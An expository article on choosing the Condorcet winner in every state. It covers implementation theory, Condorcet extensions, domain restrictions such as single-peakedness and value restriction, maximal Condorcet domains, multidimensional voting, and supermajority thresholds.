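# Choosing the Condorcet winner in every state: existence, manipulation and implementation

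## What does it mean to choose the Condorcet winner in every state?

A Condorcet winner is an alternative that a strict majority of voters prefers to each other alternative, taken one at a time. It need not be any voter's first choice. If three voters rank a, b and c first, respectively, and all rank x second, then x wins each comparison by two votes to one. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued for electing such a candidate in a 1785 essay and saw that some elections have none. Ramon Llull had proposed similar ideas in the 13th century, but nobody knew this until some of his lost manuscripts were found in 2001 (Puppe and Slinko, 2025, *Condorcet Domains*).

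The usual argument for choosing the Condorcet winner is stability. If a group chooses any other alternative, a majority prefers the Condorcet winner to it. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) gives this as the motive for choosing the Condorcet winner. Finding the Condorcet winner is easy when the voters' true rankings are known. It is harder to write rules, before learning the rankings, that will select the Condorcet winner whatever the rankings turn out to be. Social choice theory describes this goal, and implementation theory, which draws on game theory, studies whether any set of rules achieves it.

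### Rankings and majorities

Take a finite set of alternatives and a finite set of voters. Each voter has a ranking of the alternatives from best to worst, without ties, and the string abc stands for the ranking with a first, b second and c last. A profile lists all the voters' rankings, one for each voter. For two alternatives x and y, the margin of x over y is

m(x, y) = (number of voters who prefer x to y) − (number of voters who prefer y to x).

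If the margin is positive, x beats y. The majority relation records which alternative beats which and leaves out by how much.

A Condorcet winner is an alternative x with m(x, y) > 0 for every other y. A profile has at most one, since two of them would have to beat each other. A weak Condorcet winner needs only m(x, y) ≥ 0 for every other y, so no alternative beats it, but some may tie with it. If there are two voters, with rankings abc and bac, then a and b are both weak Condorcet winners and there is no Condorcet winner. With an odd number of voters and no ties in their rankings, no margin can be zero, so the two notions coincide.

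The majority relation is transitive if, whenever x beats y and y beats z, x also beats z. If it is transitive and has no ties, the alternative at the top is the Condorcet winner. *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues, 2026) notes that a Condorcet winner can also exist when the majority relation is not transitive. For example, three voters with the rankings abcd, acdb and adbc all put a first, so a is the Condorcet winner, but the other alternatives form a majority cycle in which b beats c, c beats d and d beats b. A Condorcet winner and a cycle can occur together only if there are at least four alternatives. With three alternatives and an odd number of voters, a profile has either a winner or a cycle.

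### Four states

A state is a full description of what the person designing the rules does not know. In economic problems it can include people's endowments and the available technology, as in Maskin and Sjöström's *Implementation Theory* (2002). In a vote over a fixed list of alternatives, the relevant feature of a state is its profile. A social choice function assigns one alternative to each state, while a social choice correspondence assigns a non-empty set of alternatives. The Condorcet function is the social choice function that assigns each state its Condorcet winner, so it exists on a family of states only if every state in the family has one.

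Four states with three voters and three alternatives show most of what can happen. For each state, the table gives the rankings of voters 1, 2 and 3, then the winner of each pairwise vote and the two voters who form the majority.

| State | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | a against b | b against c | a against c | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | abc | bac | cab | a (voters 1, 3) | b (voters 1, 2) | a (voters 1, 2) | a |
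| B | abc | bca | cba | b (voters 2, 3) | b (voters 1, 2) | c (voters 2, 3) | b |
| C | acb | bca | cab | a (voters 1, 3) | c (voters 1, 3) | c (voters 2, 3) | c |
| Z | abc | bca | cab | a (voters 1, 3) | b (voters 1, 2) | c (voters 2, 3) | none |

Every pairwise vote ends two to one. In state A, alternative a beats both rivals, as b does in state B and c does in state C. In state Z, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, so each alternative loses to one other by a two-thirds majority. According to *Condorcet Domains of Degree at most Seven* (2023), Condorcet described cycles of this form on pages 56 to 61 of his essay.

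In all four states, voter 1 ranks a first, voter 2 ranks b first, and voter 3 ranks c first, so counting first choices always gives a three-way tie. The states differ only in which alternatives each voter ranks second and third, and the Condorcet winner depends on that order.

### Why the planner needs a mechanism

Implementation theory calls the designer of the rules the planner. In a national election, she represents the people who write the constitution, who fix the procedure long before they know the candidates. Suppose she wants the Condorcet winner and knows that it is a in state A, b in state B and c in state C, the only possible states. If she also knew which state had occurred, she could decree the result. She doesn't, so she has to rely on the voters, who know the state but care about the outcome and have no particular wish to help her.

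She can design a mechanism, which specifies what each voter may do (mark a ballot, send a message, vote yes or no) and which alternative results from each combination of actions. To predict the result, she needs an account of how voters behave. The standard one is Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions from which no voter can gain by changing only their own action. This prediction usually assumes that the voters know the state, including one another's rankings.

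Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, uses an example with two people and four sources of energy to show how an authority can achieve the outcome it wants without knowing which outcome that is. The authority must choose one source for Alice and Bob, and wants the one that both of them rank first or second. In state 1, Alice's ranking is gas, oil, coal, nuclear and Bob's is nuclear, oil, coal, gas, so the authority wants oil. In state 2, Alice's ranking is nuclear, gas, coal, oil and Bob's is oil, gas, coal, nuclear, so it wants gas. Asking them for the state and tossing a coin when they disagree does not work. Alice will always answer "state 2" because she prefers gas to oil in both states, and Bob will always answer "state 1" because he prefers oil to gas in both, so the authority will toss the coin every time.

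Maskin's alternative is to let Alice choose Top or Bottom while Bob chooses Left or Right, with these results:

| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: Top | oil | coal |
| Alice: Bottom | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Bob prefers oil to coal and nuclear to gas, so he does better with Left whatever Alice does. Alice prefers oil to nuclear, so she plays Top against Left, and the only equilibrium gives oil. In state 2, Alice does better with Bottom whatever Bob does. Bob prefers gas to nuclear, so he plays Right against Bottom, and the only equilibrium gives gas. The authority gets the outcome it wants in both states without learning which one holds.

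The uniqueness of these equilibria matters. In the example with states A, B and C, suppose the planner asks each voter to name the state. If at least two voters agree, she picks the Condorcet winner of the state they named; otherwise she picks a. In state A, everyone answering "A" is an equilibrium, because no single voter can change the outcome by answering differently. But for the same reason, everyone answering "B" is also an equilibrium, and the outcome is then b, although voters 1 and 3 both prefer a. Maskin and Sjöström identify this as the general weakness of mechanisms that only make honesty an equilibrium, since they may have dishonest equilibria too.

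A mechanism implements a social choice rule if, in every state, the set of its equilibrium outcomes is exactly the set of alternatives that the rule assigns to that state. Maskin and Sjöström call this full implementation. Weak implementation requires only that, in every state, an equilibrium exist and every equilibrium outcome be one of the rule's alternatives, so some of those alternatives may never arise. The two are equivalent for a rule that assigns a single alternative to each state, such as the Condorcet function. Whether a mechanism exists that implements a rule depends on the equilibrium concept and on the family of states. For Nash equilibrium, the main obstacle is Maskin monotonicity, a condition on how the chosen alternative may change from one state to another. Dropping states from the family never makes implementation harder, because the mechanism then has to succeed in fewer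 states.

### Mixing rankings from different states

States A, B and C each have a Condorcet winner, so a planner who is sure that one of these states holds has a well-defined goal. But rankings taken from different states can form a cycle. Voter 1 has the ranking abc in state A, voter 2 has bca in state B, and voter 3 has cab in state C. Together these rankings form Z, in which a majority prefers a to b, a majority prefers b to c, and a majority prefers c to a.

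Across A, B and C, each voter has two possible rankings: abc or acb for voter 1, bac or bca for voter 2, and cab or cba for voter 3. These rankings combine into eight profiles, six of which have a Condorcet winner. The other two are Z and the profile (acb, bac, cba), in which a beats c, c beats b and b beats a, the reverse of the cycle in Z.

A family of states is a product if it contains every profile formed by picking, separately for each voter, a ranking that the voter has in some state of the family. When a family is not a product, as with A, B and C, one voter's ranking carries information about another's. Someone who learns that voter 1 has abc and voter 2 has bca can conclude that the state is B and that voter 3 has cba. In a product family, knowing the rankings of voters 1 and 2 would not rule out any of voter 3's possible rankings.

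The set of all profiles with a Condorcet winner, the largest family on which the Condorcet function exists, is not a product either. Campbell and Kelly (2003), in *A strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule*, give a short argument for three or more voters. Whatever ranking one voter has, x is the Condorcet winner if everyone else puts x first. So each voter can have any ranking in some profile in the family. If the family were a product, it would therefore have to contain every profile, including cyclic ones with no Condorcet winner.

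Z differs from A only in voter 2's ranking, from B only in voter 3's, and from C only in voter 1's. So in each of these three states, one voter can give the planner ballots that match no possible state by reporting a false ranking. Results about strategy-proofness, meaning that no voter ever gains from a false report, depend on whether such reports are allowed.

### What to do about the cycle

The Condorcet function has no value at Z. One response is to assume that the true state always has a Condorcet winner, which excludes states like Z. The goal can then still be to choose the Condorcet winner in every state. The assumption is reasonable where the planner has grounds for it, for instance if the alternatives lie on a line from left to right and voters prefer those closer to their own position. But it restricts only the voters' true rankings. Voter 2 can still submit bca in state A, and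 a mechanism that collects rankings still has to specify an outcome for the ballots abc, bca, cab.

Another is to extend the function to states like Z. A Condorcet extension is a rule that picks only the Condorcet winner wherever one exists and follows some other procedure elsewhere. Every extension therefore picks a in state A, b in B and c in C. Condorcet proposed an extension for three alternatives that disregards the smallest majority when the majorities form a cycle. Suppose four voters have the ranking abc, three have bca and two have cab. Then a beats b by six to three, b beats c by seven to two, and c beats a by five to four. Disregarding the last majority leaves the order a, b, c, so a wins. Brandt and colleagues show that, for three alternatives, this rule agrees with maximin, which picks the alternative whose worst margin is highest, and with several rules that later authors proposed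 under other names.

Condorcet extensions can differ sharply when there is no Condorcet winner. Black's rule, for example, then picks the alternative with the highest Borda score, which is the sum of its margins over all the others. Suppose three voters rank the alternatives abc, one bca and four cab. Then c beats a by five to three and ties with b, so c is a weak Condorcet winner and maximin picks it. The Borda scores are 4 for a, −6 for b and 2 for c, so Black's rule picks a. Both rules are Condorcet extensions because the definition's requirement applies only when there is a strict Condorcet winner.

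At Z the three margins are equal, so there is no smallest majority to disregard and Condorcet's proposal does not select a winner. If we rename a as b, b as c and c as a, the rankings abc, bca and cab become bca, cab and abc, which are the same three rankings held by different voters. A rule that treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike must therefore select all three alternatives or none. An extension that picks just one has to favour some alternative (say, the first in the alphabet) or some voter.

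Choosing the Condorcet winner also has a drawback unrelated to ties. H. P. Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that every Condorcet extension violates reinforcement, which requires that if two separate electorates choose the same winner, their union chooses it too. Brandt and colleagues found by computer search that with three alternatives, every Condorcet extension violates reinforcement when there are eight or more voters, but some refinements of maximin satisfy it when there are seven or fewer. A planner with a fixed list of voters can ignore this objection, but someone choosing a rule for elections in general may not want to.

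The remaining response is to accept a set. The most common choice is the top cycle, also called the Smith set or the Condorcet set, which is the smallest non-empty set of alternatives whose members each beat every alternative outside it. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, in *Tournament Solutions*, call any set with this property dominant. A smallest dominant set always exists because, given any two, one contains the other. Otherwise there would be an x in only the first and a y in only the second, and each would have to beat the other, which is impossible. In state A the dominant sets are {a}, {a, b} and {a, b, c}, so the top cycle is {a}. In state Z the only dominant set is {a, b, c}, so that is the top cycle. Whenever there is a Condorcet winner, the top cycle consists of it alone, so the top cycle is a set-valued Condorcet extension. Brandt and Lederer, in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via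 Strategyproofness*, study it as a social choice correspondence in this sense.

The top cycle can include too many alternatives. In an example from Puppe and Slinko, three voters have the rankings abcd, bcda and cdab. A majority prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to a, so the top cycle contains all four alternatives, including d, even though every voter prefers c to d. A set-valued goal also changes what implementation requires. To implement the top cycle fully, a mechanism must have equilibria in state Z that lead to a, others that lead to b and others that lead to c, and the planner must accept any of these outcomes.

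### Two ambiguous terms

Some authors, such as Horan in *Implementation by Agenda Voting*, use "Condorcet social choice function" for any social choice function that gives the same outcome for two profiles with the same majority relation. (Peter Fishburn calls such rules C1.) The phrase is easily mistaken for a name for the Condorcet function or a Condorcet extension. A rule that picks a in every state satisfies Horan's definition, yet it misses the Condorcet winner in states B and C. Condorcet's own proposal for cycles does not satisfy the definition. If two of the nine voters above have abc, four have bca and three have cab, the majority relation is still the cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. But a's majority over b is now the smallest, so b wins instead of a. Horan also uses "state" for a majority relation, which merges many profiles into one state. The expression "rule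 that depends only on the majority relation" is longer but unambiguous.

"Condorcet domain" also has two meanings. In Puppe and Slinko's work, and in most of the mathematical literature, it is a set of rankings such that whenever an odd number of voters all have rankings from the set, their majority relation is transitive. In Brandt, Lederer and Tausch's *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (2023), it is the set of all profiles that have a Condorcet winner. We call the first an *acyclic set of rankings* and the second the *full Condorcet domain*. Faliszewski and colleagues also use "weak Condorcet domain" for a set of rankings that guarantees an odd number of voters a Condorcet winner but allows cycles below it. "Weak" here does not refer to weak Condorcet winners.

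An acyclic set of rankings produces a product family, because each voter may have any ranking in the set, whatever rankings the other voters have. The full Condorcet domain also includes profiles whose rankings could form a cycle in other proportions. If two voters have abc, one has bca and none has cab, a beats both b and c. If two voters with cab join them, the majority comparisons form a cycle, in which a beats b by four to one, b beats c by three to two, and c beats a by three to two.

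## Which restrictions on preferences guarantee a Condorcet winner in every state?

Anyone who assumes that every state has a Condorcet winner should explain what prevents majority cycles. The best-known explanation is that the alternatives lie on a line, like tax rates from low to high, and that each voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side. Duncan Black worked out the consequences in 1948, and Kenneth Arrow took them up in 1951.

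### Single-peaked preferences and the median voter

An axis is an order of the alternatives from left to right, and the peak of a ranking is its top alternative. A ranking is single-peaked on the axis if, of any two alternatives on the same side of the peak, the voter prefers the one nearer to it. Alternatives on opposite sides of the peak can come in either order. For example, on the axis a, b, c, d, e, a voter with peak c may have the ranking cbade or cdeba. The last-ranked alternative is always at one of the two ends of the axis, and after it is deleted, the next-to-last is at one of the two ends of what remains. Building a single-peaked ranking of m alternatives from the bottom up therefore takes m − 1 choices between two ends, so there are 2^(m−1) such rankings.

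Suppose the number of voters is odd and all their rankings are single-peaked on the same axis. Let p be the median of the voters' peaks. Then p is the Condorcet winner, a result known as the median voter theorem. If an alternative y is to the left of p, the voters whose peaks are at p or further right form a majority. They all prefer p to y, because p either is their peak or lies between y and their peak. The same argument with left and right swapped applies if y is to the right of p.

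For example, five members of a council choose among the tax rates a (lowest) to e (highest). Members 1 and 2 rank them abcde, member 3 cbdae, member 4 dcbea and member 5 edcba. The peaks are a, a, c, d and e, so the median is c. It beats a, b and d by three votes to two and e by four to one, although a has the most first choices. A planner who knows the axis needs only the peaks to find the winner. Hervé Moulin later built a family of strategy-proof rules on this fact.

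According to Puppe (2016), *The Single-Peaked Domain Revisited*, the evidence on whether real preferences are single-peaked is mixed. Some authors argue that repeated interaction or deliberation pushes a group towards a common axis. Others doubt that single-peakedness applies where compromise is difficult and seeking one could end in deadlock. A voter who prefers either extreme to a half-measure does not have single-peaked preferences on the axis between those extremes.

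### Single-crossing preferences

The median argument also works if we can order the voters, rather than the alternatives, along a line. Preferences are single-crossing if we can order the voters so that, for each pair of alternatives x and y, everyone who prefers x is on one side of a cut-off and everyone who prefers y is on the other. Models of income taxation often order voters from poorest to richest. If one voter prefers the higher of two tax rates, so does every poorer voter.

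When the number of voters is odd, the line has a middle voter. For any pair x and y, the larger of the two groups starts from one end and contains more than half of the line, so it includes the middle voter. The majority therefore agrees with the middle voter on every pair, which makes this voter's ranking the majority relation and their first choice the Condorcet winner. This result is the representative voter theorem. The council above also satisfies the theorem's assumption, with the members in numerical order, and its majority relation is member 3's ranking, cbdae.

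When preferences are single-peaked, the majority order need not match any voter's ranking. On the axis a, b, c, d, the rankings bcda, cbad and abcd are all single-peaked, but three voters with these rankings produce the majority order bcad. The median voter's peak, b, wins, but the median voter ranks d above a and the majority does not. Single-crossing rankings also need not be single-peaked. The set {abc, acb, cab, cba} is single-crossing in the order listed, since each step swaps one pair and no pair swaps twice. It is not single-peaked on any axis, because each of the three alternatives comes last in some ranking.

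Puppe and Slinko, in *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single-Crossing Property*, proved a near-converse of the theorem. If a set of rankings always yields a representative voter when an odd number of voters draw their rankings from it, then the set is either single-crossing or a special set of exactly four rankings. One such exception is {abc, acb, bca, cba}, in which every voter ranks a first or last.

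### Sen's value restriction

In 1966 Amartya Sen found the condition that these cases share, called value restriction. Strict rankings satisfy it if, among any three alternatives, there is one that no voter ranks first of the three, one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks last. Single-peaked rankings satisfy it because no voter ranks the middle of three alternatives on the axis last. If each voter has a worst point on the axis and dislikes alternatives more the nearer they are to it, as with sites for a rubbish dump along a road, no voter ranks the middle one first. If a and b belong to one political family and c to another, so that every voter ranks c either above both or below both, no voter ranks c second. Different triples may satisfy the condition in different ways.

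To see why it rules out cycles, split the six rankings of three alternatives into two groups:

- abc, bca, cab
- acb, bac, cba

Suppose a majority prefers a to b, a majority prefers b to c and a majority prefers c to a. Any two majorities share a voter, so some voter prefers a to b and b to c, and must have the ranking abc. Similarly, some voter has bca and another has cab. This cycle therefore requires all three rankings in the first group, and the reverse cycle requires all three in the second. In either group, each alternative comes first once, second once and last once, so value restriction fails.

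The condition is also necessary if voters can hold any combination of the allowed rankings. Each ranking in the first group agrees with each ranking in the second about exactly one position. For example, abc and acb both have a first, abc and bac both have c last, and abc and cba both have b second. No other ranking puts that alternative in that position. So if a set lacks a ranking from each group, some alternative never takes some position, and the set satisfies value restriction on the triple. A set that fails value restriction must therefore contain a whole group, and three voters with one of those rankings each form a cycle. Benjamin Ward proved a version of this in 1965. According to *Condorcet Domains of Degree at most Seven*, he characterised the safe sets as those that contain no copy of Condorcet's three-candidate example. Because a safe set must lack a ranking from each group,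 it has at most four of the six rankings of three alternatives.

When the number of voters is odd, value restriction also rules out longer cycles. Suppose x1 beats x2, x2 beats x3, and so on until the last alternative beats x1. If x3 beats x1, the first three alternatives form a cycle. Otherwise x1 beats x3, and leaving out x2 gives a shorter cycle. Repeating this step eventually produces a cycle of three, which value restriction excludes. The majority relation is therefore transitive, and its top element is the Condorcet winner.

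### Even numbers of voters

Value restriction does not rule out ties when the number of voters is even. For example, the two voters in the previous section with the rankings abc and bac have single-peaked preferences on the axis a, b, c, but a and b tie, so both are weak Condorcet winners.

Strict majorities remain transitive, however. Suppose that x beats y and y beats z among an even number of voters. Margins are then even, so each of these two is at least 2. If any one voter leaves, x still beats y and y still beats z. The number of voters is now odd, so x beats z. But if x and z had tied in the full electorate, removing a voter who prefers x to z would have put z ahead. So x beats z in the full electorate too.

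With finitely many alternatives and no majority cycles, some alternative is always unbeaten. When preferences are single-peaked, the two middle peaks and every alternative between them are unbeaten, and if the two peaks coincide, that alternative is a Condorcet winner. A planner who needs a single answer can add a fictitious voter whose ranking comes from the same set of allowed rankings. This makes the number of voters odd, so the enlarged electorate has a Condorcet winner, which is unbeaten among the real voters.

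### Closed sets and median graphs

By Sen's result, the acyclic sets of rankings are those that satisfy value restriction on every triple. Sometimes an odd number of voters with rankings from such a set have a majority relation that is a ranking outside it, as with bcad in the example above. Puppe and Slinko showed that adding this ranking to the set never creates a cycle. If it did, the new ranking would complete one of the two cyclic groups on some triple. Say it orders the triple zxy, and two rankings from the set order it xyz and yzx. Take the n voters whose majority relation is the new ranking, and add n voters with each of those two rankings. The 2n added voters all prefer y to z, and they outnumber the original n. On the other two pairs they cancel out, so the original voters decide for z over x and x over y. The majority relation then has a cycle even though every voter's ranking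 is from the original set, which contradicts that set being acyclic.

A set that contains all its majority rankings is called closed, and every acyclic set can be extended to a closed one. A ranking is "between" two others if it agrees with them wherever they agree with each other. The graph of a set has one point for each ranking, and two points are joined if no third ranking in the set lies between them. Puppe and Slinko proved that the graph of a closed acyclic set is always a median graph, meaning that for any three points exactly one point lies on a shortest path between each pair of them. Conversely, every finite median graph arises from some closed acyclic set. For three voters with rankings in the set, the median of their points is their majority ranking. For example, if the voters' rankings are bcda, cbad and abcd, the majority ranking is bcad, which lies between each pair of them.

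If we join rankings that differ by one swap of neighbours, the six rankings of a, b and c form a hexagon: abc, bac, bca, cba, cab, acb and back to abc. The rankings abc, bca and cab, which produce a majority cycle, are at alternate corners. They have no median, since no corner is on a shortest path between each pair of them. The single-peaked set {abc, bac, bca, cba} is four consecutive corners, so the median of any three points in it is the middle one.

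### How large can an acyclic set be?

The more rankings an acyclic set contains, the less it demands of voters. The single-peaked rankings seemed hard to improve on, and in 1978 R. C. Johnson conjectured that no acyclic set has more than 2^(m−1) members. Johnson himself and James Abello refuted this in 1984. Peter Fishburn then found a systematic way to do better, the alternating scheme. Number the alternatives, and for any three of them look at the one with the middle number. If that number is even, the alternative must never come first of the three, and if it is odd, it must never come last. With four alternatives, nine rankings satisfy these requirements:

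1234, 1324, 3124, 1342, 3142, 3412, 4312, 3421, 4321.

That is one more than the eight single-peaked rankings. In *A family of Condorcet domains that are single-peaked on a circle*, Slinko (2023) shows that the alternatives in Fishburn's sets can be placed on a circle so that each ranking becomes single-peaked when the circle is cut at a suitable point, which varies between rankings. He also proves that Fishburn's sets, and a wider family in which any chosen alternatives take the place of the even-numbered ones, are maximal, meaning that adding any other ranking would allow a cycle. Being single-peaked on a circle does not by itself prevent cycles, since abc, bca and cab all have that property and together can produce one.

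Karpov, Markström and colleagues (2026), in *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains*, give the current records:

| Alternatives | All rankings | Single-peaked | Fishburn's scheme | Largest acyclic set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 720 | 32 | 45 | 45 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 128 | 222 | 224 |
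| 9 | 362,880 | 256 | 488 | at least 492 |
| 20 | about 2.4 × 10^18 | 524,288 | 2,115,186 | at least 3,155,366 |

Nobody knows the exact maximum for nine or more alternatives. To find large sets, Karpov and colleagues combined two copies of a large set of rankings, where each copy has one alternative that the other lacks. This leaves undecided only the triples that contain both unshared alternatives, and a computer then searched for the best conditions to put on those triples. The record for 20 alternatives implies that, in the long run, the maximum size grows by a factor of at least 2.198 per added alternative. Ran Raz had proved that the maximum for m alternatives is at most c^m for some constant c. The total number of rankings grows faster than any such power, so the share of them in even the largest acyclic set approaches zero as m increases. With eight alternatives the share is one in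 180, and the record set for 20 has about one ranking in 770 billion.

The number of rankings in a set is a crude measure of how much freedom it leaves voters. In Fishburn's set of nine rankings, alternative 2 never comes first, and in the record sets for 20 alternatives, at most six alternatives ever come first. Puppe proved that an acyclic set is single-peaked if it contains two opposite rankings, every alternative comes first in some ranking, and any two rankings are linked by a chain of swaps of neighbouring alternatives that stays within the set. An acyclic set that meets the first and third conditions but is not single-peaked must therefore have some alternative that never comes first.

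A maximal set can also have just four rankings. One example for four alternatives is {abcd, bdac, cadb, dcba}, and maximal sets of this size exist for every larger number of alternatives. *Maximal Condorcet domains. A further progress report* (Puppe and Slinko, 2024) gives Tobias Dittrich's complete list of maximal sets for four alternatives. It has 18 types, treating sets that differ only by relabelling or reversal as the same. For five alternatives there are 688 types. *A composition of Condorcet domains* (Keehan and Slinko, 2024) shows that nine of the 18 come from joining two smaller sets so that only two of the alternatives are ever ranked last.

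One conjecture in the 2024 survey linked swaps to value restriction. A set is connected if it has the chains of swaps that Puppe's theorem requires, and peak-pit if every triple has an alternative that never comes first or one that never comes last. Li (2025), in *Equivalence of Connected and Peak-Pit Maximal Condorcet Domains*, proved that a maximal acyclic set is connected exactly when it is peak-pit. The hexagon illustrates one direction, since forbidding a to come second leaves {abc, acb, bca, cba}, two separate edges with no swap between them. The harder direction was to show that a maximal peak-pit set contains a shortest chain between any two of its rankings. Zhou and Markström (2025), in *An orderly algorithm for generation of Condorcet Domains*, made complete lists easier to produce. Their program assigns a condition to one triple after another and abandons a branch as soon as relabelling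 the alternatives shows it to be a duplicate, so it never needs to store the rankings. They used it to list three restricted classes for eight alternatives.

### Acyclicity asks for more than a winner

An acyclic set guarantees a Condorcet winner from every subset of the alternatives, which is useful if candidates may drop out. But the Condorcet function requires a winner only from the full list, so a cycle among the losing alternatives doesn't affect it.

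Acyclicity also has to hold for every combination of rankings from the set, as Puppe and Slinko note in their survey. If some combinations cannot occur, much weaker conditions suffice. Suppose an odd number of voters have only the rankings abc, bca and cab. If more than half of them share a ranking, their favourite is the Condorcet winner. Otherwise, there is a cycle. A planner who knows that one ranking always has majority support therefore needs no condition on the other rankings.

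States A, B and C from the previous section are another case. Together they contain all six rankings of a, b and c, so no form of value restriction holds across the family. But no voter ranks a last in state A, b last in state B, or c last in state C. Each state is single-peaked on its own axis, with the Condorcet winner in the middle. This could happen if events determine which issue dominates an election, and that issue determines how voters line up the candidates. The planner knows that there will be an axis but not which one. That is enough for the Condorcet function to exist, but she cannot find the winner by taking the median on a fixed axis.

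### Two or more dimensions

Many decisions involve several quantities, such as spending on schools and roads. Suppose the alternatives are all the points of a plane, and each voter has an ideal point and prefers alternatives closer to it. These preferences are single-peaked along any line in the plane, but a Condorcet winner is no longer guaranteed in the plane as a whole.

When the alternatives are all the points in a plane and voters prefer points closer to their ideal points, three voters whose ideal points form a triangle are enough to rule out a Condorcet winner. If a point x is not on the line through two of the ideal points, the foot of the perpendicular from x to that line is closer to both of them, so those two voters, a majority, prefer it to x. An unbeaten point would therefore have to lie on all three lines through pairs of ideal points, but these lines have no common point.

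Charles Plott described the exceptions in *A Notion of Equilibrium and its Possibility Under Majority Rule* (1967). Suppose there are an odd number of voters, each prefers points closer to their ideal point, and exactly one has the ideal point x. Under Plott's condition, x is unbeaten only if the other voters can be paired so that x lies directly between the two ideal points of each pair. Five voters with ideal points at (0, 0), (1, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −3) satisfy this condition, and (0, 0) wins. But if the second voter's ideal point moves to (1, 0.1), three of the five prefer (−0.004, 0.08) to (0, 0). An unbeaten point must be at the median in every direction, because otherwise a majority would gain from a small step towards the median. The median of each coordinate is still 0, so no other point is unbeaten either. Almost any change in one voter's ideal point breaks the symmetry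 Plott's condition requires, so the condition holds only by coincidence.

When there is no Condorcet winner, a series of majority votes can lead from one proposal to almost any other. Suppose the ideal points of voters 1, 2 and 3 are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). The table shows the squared distance from each voter's ideal point to four proposals. A majority prefers each proposal after the first to the one above it.

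| Proposal | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voters who prefer it to the one above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 10 | 10 | |
| (2.9, 2.9) | 16.82 | 9.62 | 9.62 | 2 and 3 |
| (−2.8, 2.9) | 16.25 | 54.65 | 9.05 | 1 and 3 |
| (−2.8, −2.8) | 15.68 | 54.08 | 54.08 | 1 and 2 |

After three majority votes, the group has reached a proposal that all three voters like less than the one they started with. Each step nearly reflects the current proposal across the line through two voters' ideal points, which makes it slightly better for those two and can make it much worse for the third. Richard McKelvey proved the general result in *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1976). If three or more voters prefer proposals closer to their ideal points, and no point is at the median in every direction, then a finite chain of majority votes leads from any point to any other. The theorem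 describes the majority relation and does not predict what committees do. A committee would follow such a chain only if someone chose the proposals carefully and the voters treated each vote as if it were the last.

With an odd number of voters and two or more dimensions, nearly every state lacks a Condorcet winner, so the Condorcet function is undefined there. A planner can use the function only if she has reason to expect Plott's symmetry or can restrict the choice to a few points.

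### Larger majorities

Another way to get an unbeaten alternative in every state is to make it harder to beat one. Let n be the number of voters and m the number of alternatives, and say that one alternative beats another at threshold k if at least k voters prefer it. Joseph Greenberg proved in 1979 that every profile has an unbeaten alternative at threshold k exactly when

k ≥ n − ⌊(n − 1)/m⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. Amorós (2008), in *Unequivocal Majority and Maskin-Monotonicity*, who finds the same number in a problem about Nash implementation, gives arguments that prove both halves quickly. The n first choices are spread over m alternatives, so some alternative x is the favourite of at least ⌊(n − 1)/m⌋ + 1 voters. None of them prefers anything to x, so fewer than n − ⌊(n − 1)/m⌋ voters can unite behind a rival.

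The other half follows from an example in which successive voters have the rankings abcd, dabc, cdab and bcda, or the same pattern for another m, repeating every m voters. Each alternative has the same rival directly above it in every ranking that doesn't put it first. The first choices are spread as evenly as possible, so at most ⌊(n − 1)/m⌋ + 1 voters rank any given alternative first. At least n − ⌊(n − 1)/m⌋ − 1 voters therefore prefer its rival, and every alternative is beaten at any threshold up to that number.

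The smallest thresholds that always leave something unbeaten are:

| Voters | 2 alternatives | 3 alternatives | 4 alternatives | 5 alternatives | 10 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 101 | 51 | 68 | 76 | 81 | 91 |
| 1,001 | 501 | 668 | 751 | 801 | 901 |

With three alternatives, the required majority is about two thirds of a large electorate, and with ten it is about nine tenths. Once there are at least as many alternatives as voters, it is unanimity. Greenberg proves a parallel result for a d-dimensional policy space: if preferences are convex and the set of policies is bounded, the threshold must exceed a share d/(d + 1) of the voters. For three voters in the plane, this again requires unanimity, consistent with the triangle example.

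The drawback of a high threshold is that being "unbeaten" means little. In a group of nine with three alternatives, an alternative is unbeaten at threshold 7 even if six members would replace it with the same rival. Several alternatives can also be unbeaten when one of them is a Condorcet winner.

Greenberg's thresholds are high enough for the worst possible profile. In *On 64%-Majority Rule* (1988), Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff studied what majority is needed under more favorable conditions. They assume a very large electorate whose ideal points have a concave density on a convex region, so the density midway between any two positions is at least the average of the densities at those positions. In the basic version, voters prefer the proposal closer to their ideal point, and no proposal can win 64 percent of the vote against the mean of the ideal points, however many dimensions there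 are.

The proof is geometric. The voters who prefer a proposal y to the mean are those closer to y, and they all lie on one side of a plane through the mean (a line in two dimensions). The vote against the mean is therefore at most the largest share of the electorate that such a plane can leave on one side. Branko Grünbaum showed in 1960 that any cut through the centre of gravity of a convex body in D dimensions leaves at least (D/(D + 1))^D of the volume on each side. The region under the graph of a concave density on d dimensions is a convex body in d + 1 dimensions, and its centre of gravity lies directly above the mean voter. With D = d + 1, the largest possible vote against the mean is 57.8 percent for two policy dimensions and 59.0 percent for three. It rises towards 1 − 1/e, or 63.2 percent, as the number of dimensions grows, so it always stays below 64 percent.

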